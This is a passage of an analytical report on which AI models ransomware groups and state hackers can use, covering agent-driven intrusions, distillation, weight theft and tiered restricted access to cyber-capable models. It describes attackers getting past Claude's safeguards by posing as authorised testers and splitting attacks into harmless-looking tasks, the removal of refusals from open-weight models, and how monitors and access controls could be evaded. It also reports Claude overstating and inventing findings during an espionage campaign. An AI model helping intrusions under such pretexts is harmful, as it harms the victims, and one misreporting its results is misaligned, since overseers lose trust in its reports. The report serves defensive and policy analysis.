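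Some groups may not last long enough to benefit from a big investment in an AI model. Black Basta named its last victim in January 2025, and members left for other groups such as Cactus, according to Communications of the ACM. Check Point Research counted 14 groups that were active in the last quarter of 2025 and had disappeared by the next quarter. But departing members could take a copy of the model with them and keep using it after the group breaks up.

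### Which models were groups using in 2026?

The best-documented case is the group behind the Aur0ra ransomware. In late August, Sophos recovered files from the group's use of Cursor, a commercial coding assistant. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026) reports that the attackers gave agents logins and objectives inside victims' networks. The agents mapped the networks, searched for passwords and moved between machines with little human input. In some networks they gained administrator control, and three of those victims later appeared on Aur0ra's leak site. People still did the initial break-ins and deployed the ransomware.

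The group used Cursor's own model and others from Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot, and passed the intrusions off as authorised security tests. Sophos found that the group used Anthropic's models almost exclusively at first and added the others later, perhaps because it had moved from building tools to attacking networks. Moonshot publishes open-weight models, but using one through a commercial assistant is quite different from running a private copy.

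In other cases, the model isn't identified. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exposed Server Reveals Rhysida Affiliate’s AI Use in Cyber-Attacks* describes an affiliate of the Rhysida group who used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, for scouting and for building tools. An open-source agent can work with either a closed or an open-weight model, so the use of OpenCode doesn't show which kind the affiliate had.

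In early 2026, IBM found a program, probably written by AI, on a victim's server. It had helped the operators of Interlock ransomware keep their access for more than a week. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* calls the program "relatively unspectacular" and judges from its quality that a less advanced model wrote it. That model could have been a privately run one or a free chatbot.

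Arete (2026), a company that responds to ransomware attacks, reports that groups increasingly appear to use AI to search stolen files for information they can use in extortion. This would be a sensible first use for a private model, because the task resembles ordinary office work that even a modest model might manage, and the group wouldn't have to send a victim's files to an AI company.

The closest evidence of criminals running their own models comes from Bitsight's study of underground forums. Help Net Security reports that skilled members were turning to open-weight models on rented servers, and that some removed the refusals themselves. Bitsight didn't link this to any named ransomware group. There is good evidence that ransomware groups use AI in attacks, but no comparable public case of one fine-tuning a model for itself. A careful group could do so unnoticed, although the exposed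 files in the Aur0ra and Rhysida cases show that not all groups are careful.

### Cases between crime and the state

Black Basta may have had protection from the Russian state. GG told a colleague that after his arrest abroad in June 2024, he asked Russian authorities for a "green corridor" and they flew in to get him out. He sent no messages between 20 June and 3 July, which fits the arrest but doesn't confirm his account of the rescue. Such protection could give a group more time to develop a model by letting it keep its staff and servers for longer, but it wouldn't by itself give the group a better model to start from. GG's marketplace ChatGPT accounts suggest nobody in the Russian government was supplying him with one, at least in 2024.

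North Korea's hackers steal money for a state. Garcia (2025), in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto*, cites Chainalysis' estimate that the country took roughly 59% of the more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency stolen that year. That is about $2 billion, more than twice what all ransomware groups combined received. An assessor who classified these hackers by motive would put them with the criminals and could badly underestimate their resources. But belonging to a state doesn't guarantee a better model. Unless North Korea trains, steals or receives a frontier model, its hackers have to choose from much the same models as a rich ransomware group, though they have more money and people to adapt them.

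Affiliates are difficult to place because their skill and resources vary widely. Azazel, an affiliate of a group called The Gentlemen, was effectively running a small ransomware business. He had more than 50 terabytes of storage on his own servers and used an AI agent to run attacks. He also ran his own leak site and kept the group's share of the ransoms from it.

At the other extreme, an affiliate may have little skill and depend on the core's tools. The JadePuffer attack shows how much those tools could matter. According to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, a person chose the victim, set up the servers and found the first login details before the AI agent took over. The agent's two mistakes, the irreversible encryption and the doubtful bitcoin address, were in work that a ransomware core normally handles.

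In a second attack a few days later, JadePuffer used a purpose-built program that locked each victim's files with a key the attacker could recover. An affiliate of an established group would normally have had such a program from the start. ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* predicted in mid-2026 that AI agents would reshape affiliates' work within 6 to 12 months, but found that the programs agents produced on their own were unreliable.

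A baseline for measuring uplift to such an affiliate must include the core's tools, because the affiliate would have them even without AI. The core can also share its AI tools. Sophos believes that the group behind Aur0ra used AI to test whether its malware could avoid detection and then gave similar technology to its associates. If a core ran an adapted open-weight model for its affiliates, even the least skilled affiliates could use it without renting a GPU or knowing how to remove the model's refusals.

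## What model access do states have that criminals lack?

A state can do anything with an open-weight model that a rich ransomware group can, and it has more staff and better data. Some states could also train a near-frontier model, get one from a domestic company or steal one. But there is little public evidence of state hackers using models obtained in these ways. Where investigators could identify the model a state group used, it was usually a commercial one such as Claude or Gemini, which criminals can use too.

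### Training a model

GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, which is nearly eight times RAND's $10 million limit for an OC4 operation but less than 8% of the $1 billion limit for OC5. A leading model in 2026 probably costs far more, and a government would also need many advanced chips and specialists whom AI companies pay very well. In practice, few states have the option of training their own. The United States has OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. China has Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, whose best models trail the American ones by months. Companies elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, train large models but have not kept up with the leaders.

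A government can get a model from a company under its laws instead of training one itself. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. No public case shows an agency using that law to get an AI model, but a Chinese company would have trouble refusing such a request. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies fill government orders before others. It is much less clear that the act would let him force a developer to build a model for hacking. American agencies can also get models by agreement with the developers.

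A Chinese agency could get a model's weights before the public does. The public had to wait about 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, a closed model, for the weights of GLM-5.3, which roughly matched it. An agency that received those weights a month before Z.ai launched its own service would have waited 98 days. It could also ask for a version without refusal training, or one that the company had trained on secret data. These advantages are inferred from what the law and the technology allow.

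Some Chinese companies claim to have models they haven't published. In June 2026, Axios reported that 360 Technology, a Chinese security company, said it had developed its own version of Mythos. Outsiders can't yet test the model, so the claim is unverified.

### Adapting an open-weight model

Fine-tuning is far cheaper. Sysdig estimates that rebuilding a fine-tuned model costs $75,000 to $500,000, which is at most 5% of an OC4 budget. A ransomware group can afford that too, so the state's advantage is mostly its data. An intelligence service may have years of undisclosed exploits, and records of which methods worked in which networks. A model trained on this material could learn techniques that no public text describes. We don't know how much better at hacking it would become, because a service that had tried this would have strong reasons to keep the results secret.

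China's military and arms industry have used open-weight models for work other than hacking. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's (PLA) Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT to process intelligence and answer questions about operations. They started with an early version of Llama, from the American company Meta, and trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. In 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek. Neither case shows that anyone has fine-tuned a model to hack.

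A group can also get some of the benefit of private records without changing a model's weights. Chinese-speaking operators whom Anthropic calls GTG-10007 kept target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions in files that their agents read at the start of each session. The agents also consulted a growing collection of notes on vulnerabilities. In a single month, one of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

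But the group did this with Claude, so its secrets passed through Anthropic's servers. It could have used the same files privately with an open-weight model on its own machines.

### Stealing the weights

In their RAND report on model weights, Nevo and colleagues match five levels of attacker (OC1 to OC5) with five levels of security (SL1 to SL5). A developer at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 operation, such as a crime syndicate's, from stealing its weights, but should expect a determined OC4 operation to succeed. They thought that protection against OC5 would take years of further investment.

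When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company. In 2026, developers have mostly described the attacks they have seen rather than those they could stop. Google wrote in a February 2026 report, quoted in TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage*, that it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled and usually state-backed hacking groups. Anthropic says GTG-50020, the criminal who wanted an unreleased Claude model, never got into the company's own systems.

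No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. The closest cases involve other secrets. In 2024, for example, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while working with Chinese companies. The lack of a known theft of weights is only weak evidence that none has happened, because the attackers most able to steal them are also the most able to hide it.

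Stolen weights lose their value quickly. A state that steals a closed model on its release day is only four to seven months ahead of everyone who waits for a free equivalent. An operation at RAND's OC4 level can last a year, so the first model it targets might be out of date before the thieves reach it. Theft makes more sense for a state that can stay inside a developer's network and copy each new model, including unreleased ones. The state would need the hardware to run them, but it could probably remove any refusals as cheaply as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3.

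### Distillation

A company can also copy some of a closed model's ability without access to its weights. In *distillation*, developers collect a strong model's answers to many requests and train a weaker model to produce similar ones. The strong model's step-by-step reasoning is especially useful because it shows the weaker model how to reach an answer. Developers can also have the strong model grade the weaker model's attempts, then train the weaker model to get higher grades.

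Developers routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) describes a debate of many years over where standard industry practice ends and fraud begins. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month, according to The Next Web. In September, Anthropic reported much larger numbers and more companies:

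| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May–July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May–July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

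Some of the exchanges didn't produce new training data for a rival model. Most of Z.ai's went towards cleaning up answers it had already collected. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers. All the counts come from Anthropic, which is also the company making the accusations.

Z.ai's campaign is the most relevant to hacking. Anthropic reports that before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, its researchers made hacking puzzles from public vulnerability data. They first tried to collect solutions from Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up when its cyber safeguards spoiled the results. They then used another American company's leading model to solve the puzzles and Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions, because they judged that both had weaker safeguards.

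The American government has largely accepted the companies' account. In a memorandum signed on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation (PBS News, 2026). The memorandum commits the government to share information with American developers and to consider ways to hold the distillers accountable. The day before it was signed, a House committee approved a bill that would authorise sanctions.

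### How much ability carries over?

Kratsios wrote that distilled models appear comparable to the original only on selected benchmarks and do not match its full performance. Lebovic (2026) argues in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was true until early 2026 but no longer holds consistently. His evidence includes GLM-5.1's win over Opus 4.6 on ten private hacking tests. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, also allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, regularly beat it too. A small Qwen model that can run on a laptop did better than Opus 4.6 in some of the scenarios, though Lebovic says it couldn't replace Opus in general. The newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still beat GLM-5.1.

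A distilled model can outperform the model it learned from because its developers can also train it on hacking tasks that a program checks, rewarding it whenever an exploit works. Lebovic's results therefore refute the idea that a distilled model must be weaker, but they can't show how much it learned from Claude. Some of these models may not have been distilled. Researchers at the company Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but Axios presents this as unproven, and Z.ai did not respond.

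Anthropic makes the stronger claim that a distilled model can gain dangerous cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about hacking, because the model picks up general reasoning. This is plausible, since hacking depends heavily on programming and planning, but Anthropic bases the claim on its own research and gives no scores. A convincing test would be to train two copies of the same model, only one of them on Claude's answers, and compare how well they hack.

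Anthropic also has a policy interest in the answer. It supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that Chinese progress doesn't show the limits have failed, because that progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports action against distillation but acknowledges that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any one company's models. The House bill would require the government to assess this.

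Anthropic and Kratsios warn that distilled models lack the original's safeguards. That loss matters less for open-weight models, because their refusals are cheap to remove anyway.

It is also unclear whether distillation gives state hackers anything criminals lack. Anthropic attributes the distillation campaigns to companies. Just Security argues that the copied abilities could reach China's military and intelligence services through the country's strategy of sharing civilian technology with its armed forces. That may be right, but Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot also publish weights, and criminals in other countries can download those as soon as Chinese intelligence officers can. Distillation helps the state more than criminals only if a company gives the state something it doesn't publish.

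### State hackers with ordinary accounts

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, a product any customer could buy. The group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes in detail how people and Claude divided the work. A person chose the target. Claude then spent one to four hours mapping the target's systems, looking for a weakness and writing an exploit. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Once inside, Claude collected passwords, tried them on other machines and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Extracting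 a database took two to six hours of Claude's work and five to twenty minutes of a person's.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. If an exploit took four hours of Claude's time and ten minutes of a person's, one operator could in principle supervise 24 attacks at once. The real number was probably much lower, because people had to check everything Claude reported. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries.

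The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless separately. Most of their tools were free and open-source, and they built little beyond the software that connected Claude to those tools. This state group used the same model as GTG-2002, the extortionist who had attacked hospitals and emergency services, and its pretext was much like the one the Aur0ra ransomware group would use a year later. One clear difference is that, after the break-ins, the state group apparently handed its access to other teams for longer operations.

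A Russian case suggests that even elite services use commercial models. Anthropic links a group it calls GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. Its agents watched for security products that detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until nothing detected it. The group also took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to reach guests' devices. Microsoft had described that method in July 2026, which gives part of Anthropic's account some independent support.

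The evidence for a state link is weaker for GTG-10007, the group with the notes on vulnerabilities. The group used automated tools to scout foreign governments and gather material that matched Chinese intelligence priorities. But two of its operators were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic found that all of the group's hands-on attacks were against victims inside China. The operators may have been contractors, or students hoping to become contractors.

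Other providers have seen similar behaviour for years. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI said they had closed accounts used by Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean groups. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that attackers were mostly using its models to do familiar things faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found similar productivity gains in scouting, deception and malware development in the last quarter of 2025. Security Affairs reported that a North Korean group, UNC2970, used Google's Gemini to research its targets. TechNadu reported that the Chinese group UNC795 used Gemini to fix code and develop tools for attacking web servers.

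By November 2026 Google was reporting more automation. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) says criminals and suspected Chinese spies were testing the same open-source attack tools, such as PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI. Google also found one China-linked group building its own tool, most likely for spying. This is evidence that a state group was building its own software to direct a model, but not that it was building its own model.

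Anthropic concludes that AI has largely closed the gap in capability between state hackers and criminals, who now differ mainly in what they want. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a similar warning. The cases support this for access to commercial models, but they don't show that criminals now have everything a state has. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models or other providers to avoid being watched. A state group using the same model as a criminal also still has its own exploits, trained staff and often years to spend on a target.

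### Why would a state accept being watched?

A spy who uses Claude gives an American company a record of the operation. Anthropic learned GTG-20006's targets, the names of its malware and the online handle of one of its operators, and published details that help victims detect the group. GTG-10007 risked more, because Anthropic could see what the group had found in a major security product before the group had made full use of those findings.

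In 2025, GTG-1002 may have accepted the risk of being detected by a provider because open-weight models trailed further behind, and running one privately would have meant giving up a lot of ability. That reason became weaker in 2026 as the lag shrank. If more state groups have switched to private models as a result, providers will find fewer of them, and their safeguards will appear to be working.

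Getting caught also does a state little harm. Anthropic took ten days to map GTG-1002's operation and banned accounts as it found them, but nobody was arrested as a result and the group could buy new accounts. Using a commercial account can also help hide a state's involvement, because many people use the same models for similar work and the traffic doesn't point to a government the way a rare custom tool might.

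An intelligence service could use Claude for tasks where secrecy matters less, such as writing phishing emails and scanning public websites, and keep a private model for its best exploits. If so, providers would see only the routine work and could easily mistake it for all of the work. We would expect a careful service to divide its work this way, but no public evidence shows one doing so.

Some government users chose Chinese AI services, presumably believing that no American company would read what they typed, but the services passed their requests to Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic reports that someone probably affiliated with the PLA asked Moonshot's Kimi to analyse footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to see if one person was behaving abnormally, and Moonshot sent the request to Claude. DeepSeek also passed on requests from an IT worker who handled data for a Russian defence agency,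 including working passwords for a government database. Russian officials who use DeepSeek are also trusting a Chinese company, so even a provider from a friendly country may not be safe enough for the most sensitive work.

### Differences among states

| States | Best model their hackers could plausibly use | Evidence for that access | Models their hackers have used |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A domestic developer's best model | Supply by agreement is documented, use in attacks mostly inferred | Little public evidence |
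| China | An unpublished model from a domestic company | Inferred | Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, according to the providers |
| Russia, Iran, North Korea | An adapted open-weight model | Inferred from public weights and low costs | Commercial models, according to the providers |
| States that buy hacking services | Whatever the seller has | Inferred | Claude, used by spyware vendors, according to Anthropic |

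The United States looks unusually restrained in the table partly because American companies publish most of the public cases and have little reason to expose their own government's operations. The lack of American cases is therefore almost no evidence of what American hackers use.

Russia, Iran and North Korea have skilled hackers, but no public evidence suggests any of them can train a model near the frontier. Money isn't always the obstacle, since North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and renting eight GPUs for a year would cost about 0.01% of that. But training a leading model takes far more chips, and sanctioned countries have trouble buying or renting so many. These states can still download the best open-weight model and adapt it with a larger and more experienced team than a ransomware group has. Their hackers also still use Western services. Google's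 November report identified Iranian and North Korean groups using AI tools, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, and in August 2025 Anthropic had described a North Korean scheme that used Claude to get jobs by fraud.

China has the largest documented use of foreign commercial models and the best domestic alternatives outside the United States. An assessor who looked only at GTG-1002 would underestimate what Chinese state hackers could use. But a Chinese contractor with a deadline may still choose Claude, so the best Chinese model doesn't reliably predict what a particular group will use.

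States that buy hacking from private companies may know very little about the models those companies use. Anthropic lists commercial spyware vendors among the users it banned. A vendor can spread the cost of adapting a model over several governments, much as the core of a ransomware group can share an adapted model with its affiliates. A small state with no AI industry and few hackers of its own could therefore have better access than its budget or skills would suggest, as long as the vendor is willing to sell to it.

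## Who is given frontier models with fewer restrictions?

Some customers get a version of a frontier model that refuses or blocks fewer requests than the publicly available version. Government agencies can negotiate such a version by contract. Security teams can apply for one through a vetted access programme, where the developer first checks who they are and what they plan to do with the model.

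### Models for government agencies

Anthropic supplies American national security agencies with separate models called Claude Gov. These models can run in top secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). Anthropic says they refuse less when working with classified information and better understand intelligence and defence documents. This makes them more useful to an analyst summarising secret reports, but it doesn't show that they will help break into a foreign network.

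The terms of use can differ too. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with government customers, according to its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026). When the company announced its first exceptions in 2024, it let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis but kept its ban on malicious cyber operations. It is unclear whether a lawful operation by an American agency would count as malicious. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that American agencies have reportedly used Claude for cyber operations, but that term covers both defence and attack.

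Other developers have similar arrangements. In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's government programme offers custom models for national security on a limited basis. By May 2026 the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems.

OpenAI and xAI accepted the US defence department's demands over terms of use, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. The department wanted to use the models in all legal applications, which would presumably include hacking operations that American law permits. But a contract doesn't change a model's weights, so a model trained to refuse to write exploits may go on refusing until somebody retrains it.

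An agency that runs a model on its own classified network also largely avoids the developer's monitoring.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the winter of 2025–26, Anthropic and the Department of Defense tried to agree on new terms for Claude. Anthropic asked for two exceptions to "all lawful uses", neither of which concerned hacking. One was for fully autonomous weapons, because it considered current models too unreliable for them, and the other was for mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of their rights. The department argued that the exceptions were unnecessary because existing law and military policy already covered both.

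After the talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court. In August a federal judge in California struck down one of them, finding that the Defense Department had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

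According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), two pieces of evidence persuaded the appeals court. Researchers at a government agency had put questions to Claude that it wouldn't answer, and Anthropic had said that its terms ruled out a possible military operation. The court found it reasonable for the Department of War to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

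The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivering it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court found that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also relied on the model's refusals of government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them. These refusals are evidence that even a government customer can't count on a model to follow every request.

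The designation was still in force in late November. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and 17 former national security officials supported the request, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed it on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request.

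On 20 November Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, told CNBC that the department wasn't using Claude for "war activities" or anything else Anthropic prohibits. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, a broader restriction than the two exceptions the company describes. In May he had called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was dealing with, so the dispute may not decide whether American state hackers get Mythos.

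Neither side depends much on the other. The contract was worth at most $200 million, about 0.4% of the $47 billion in annual revenue Anthropic was on course for in May. The department can use models from Anthropic's competitors, though the former officials cite its continued interest in Mythos as a sign that the department loses something by excluding Anthropic.

### Fable and Mythos: one model with different safeguards

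Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. By June, the programme had grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic said the two were the same underlying model, with the cyber safeguards lifted in Mythos. Versions 5.1 and 5.2, released in September and November, follow the same pattern.

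Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes the public safeguards. A detector monitors the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and flags anything that seems related to hacking. A separate language model then checks the flagged conversation and helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead.

With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built a complete exploit in 222 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (54%), more than four times as many as GLM-5.3. Fable 5.1 has the same weights, but its safeguards were triggered so consistently on cyber tests that it performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. When Anthropic set Fable 5 to block such requests without passing them on, the model made no progress. Those tests didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards.

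Anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards therefore gains a lot. Anthropic says outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a public bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, though AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic describes jailbreaking Fable 5.1 as "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no cyber uplift over Opus 4.8. That seems too strong, because every customer can use Fable 5.1, the stronger model, to search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic allows this because defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers more often have only the compiled program. But open-source code is public, so an attacker who targets open-source software may get some help with the first stage of an attack.

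Even the name Mythos doesn't identify one model condition. Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered it in three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and as part of a product called Claude Security:

| Version | Who can get it | Cyber work it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Fable | The public | Finding flaws in source code, but not penetration testing or exploit development |
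| Mythos in Claude Security | Claude Enterprise customers | Scanning the customer's code and suggesting patches |
| Mythos, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and checking whether a flaw is real |
| Mythos, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Mythos, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

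Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Safeguards may also block approved users from work their tier allows. Anthropic says its results from tests without safeguards reflect what approved cyber users can get. That may be roughly true of Specialized Access, but users with Defense Access get much less.

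### How does Anthropic check applicants?

Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. They show a government photo ID, describe the work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon, under an earlier version of the programme.

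Getting Red Team Access takes at least two weeks. An established testing firm needs one proof of its work, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a recent client reference, test report or statement of work. Anthropic and the US government review every application for Specialized Access together.

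Few OC1 or OC2 criminals could meet the conditions for Red Team Access. An intelligence service could meet them by running a real testing company as a front, and perhaps a ransomware group of Conti's size could too. Conti's recruiters hid the nature of the work from applicants, so the front company's certified testers might not know who they worked for.

Anthropic also considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over access, and who will ultimately benefit from the work. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It might therefore reject an intelligence service that applied openly but approve that service's front company.

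### What does Anthropic still monitor?

Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable and Mythos for 30 days, including traffic that passes through other companies' cloud services. It says it uses the data only for safety and doesn't train models on it. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and the verification programme requires by default that people can review the flags. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access at any time.

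Some organisations are exempt from data retention, and the exemption still applies when they use the verification programme for their own internal work. Anthropic presumably trusts these customers, but it would have much less evidence if one of their employees misused Mythos.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. An approved tester who names a target and says its owner has agreed may well get help even if the owner hasn't, so monitoring has to catch misuse that the model doesn't refuse.

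### OpenAI and Z.ai

OpenAI has a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In April 2026 it restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

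When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it said its Daybreak programme would widen access and bring less restrictive cyber safeguards. By November OpenAI also had GPT-6 Cyber, a model that can find and exploit security flaws, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

Z.ai announced its own "trusted access" programme with GLM-5.3 in August. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that the company reserved the model's most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. It also added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. A researcher at Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told them he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying the release of weights for safety reasons.

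The programme mattered much less once Z.ai published the weights, because Z.ai can control access only on its own servers. Anthropic can keep access to Fable and Mythos separate only because it has never published their weights.

### How restricted access could leak

An approved user could misuse a model or let somebody else use it. Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members to Specialized Access, which allows up to 25 users per organisation. If all of the roughly 200 members filled all 25 places, about 5,000 people could use Mythos with the fewest restrictions, and five of them would be dishonest even if the rate were only one in a thousand.

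Anthropic requires background checks for the two higher tiers, but the organisations themselves attest that they have done the checks. Defense Access doesn't require them and has no default limit on users.

Theft is another risk, because an approved tester's key is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one. Customers who use Red Team or Specialized Access through Anthropic's developer console must turn off API keys. Defense Access accepts keys that expire within seven days, but Anthropic plans to stop accepting them on 15 December 2026. Those rules would have hampered the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who used one victim's key for about three weeks.

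The two higher tiers also require a login method that resists phishing. That makes passwords harder to steal, but an infostealer can still copy the session cookie after the user logs in. Red Team Access requires devices that the organisation controls, and Specialized Access also requires malware protection on those devices. A freelance researcher with Defense Access may use a personal laptop.

In at least one reported leak, an unauthorised group accessed Anthropic's "most dangerous AI", apparently Mythos Preview, days after its launch, according to a VKTR headline. No public report links an attack to that access, but Anthropic could easily miss an intruder who used an approved account for what looked like ordinary security testing.

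### Which governments are left out?

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic then shut off both models for all customers. The government lifted the order on 30 June. The episode showed American allies that the US government could suddenly end their access to a leading model.

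Access has remained uneven since then. Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations when it came out in September, according to tbreak. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. Particle.news' *Anthropic Expands Restricted Mythos Access to Roughly 150–200 Organizations* reports that Anthropic had invited the European Union's cybersecurity agency and bodies linked to NATO to join Glasswing.

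Membership of the programme wouldn't entitle an allied intelligence service to use Mythos for espionage, because the programme covers only authorised security work. For that, the service would need a separate agreement with Anthropic and probably American approval. China's agencies have even less chance of getting Mythos openly, but they may be able to get unpublished models from Chinese companies, which most American allies can't.

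An allied government that fears another shutdown has good reason to keep a copy of an open-weight model, because nobody else can switch it off, and the most capable open-weight models are currently Chinese.

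## Do helpful-only models show what a state could do?

Helpful-only models, which never learned to refuse harmful requests, only partly show what a state could do. They show roughly what an attacker could get from a model just by running it. A state with the same model could probably do better, because it could add skilled staff, secret exploits and further training, though a state without the model might do much worse.

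Testers rely on such versions because they can't examine whatever models intelligence services run in private.

### What does "safeguards off" mean?

The phrase can describe three different model conditions:

- a helpful-only model, run without filters
- a finished model that still has its trained refusals, but whose outer filters the developer has switched off
- a model that somebody has trained further to attack computers, after removing any refusals

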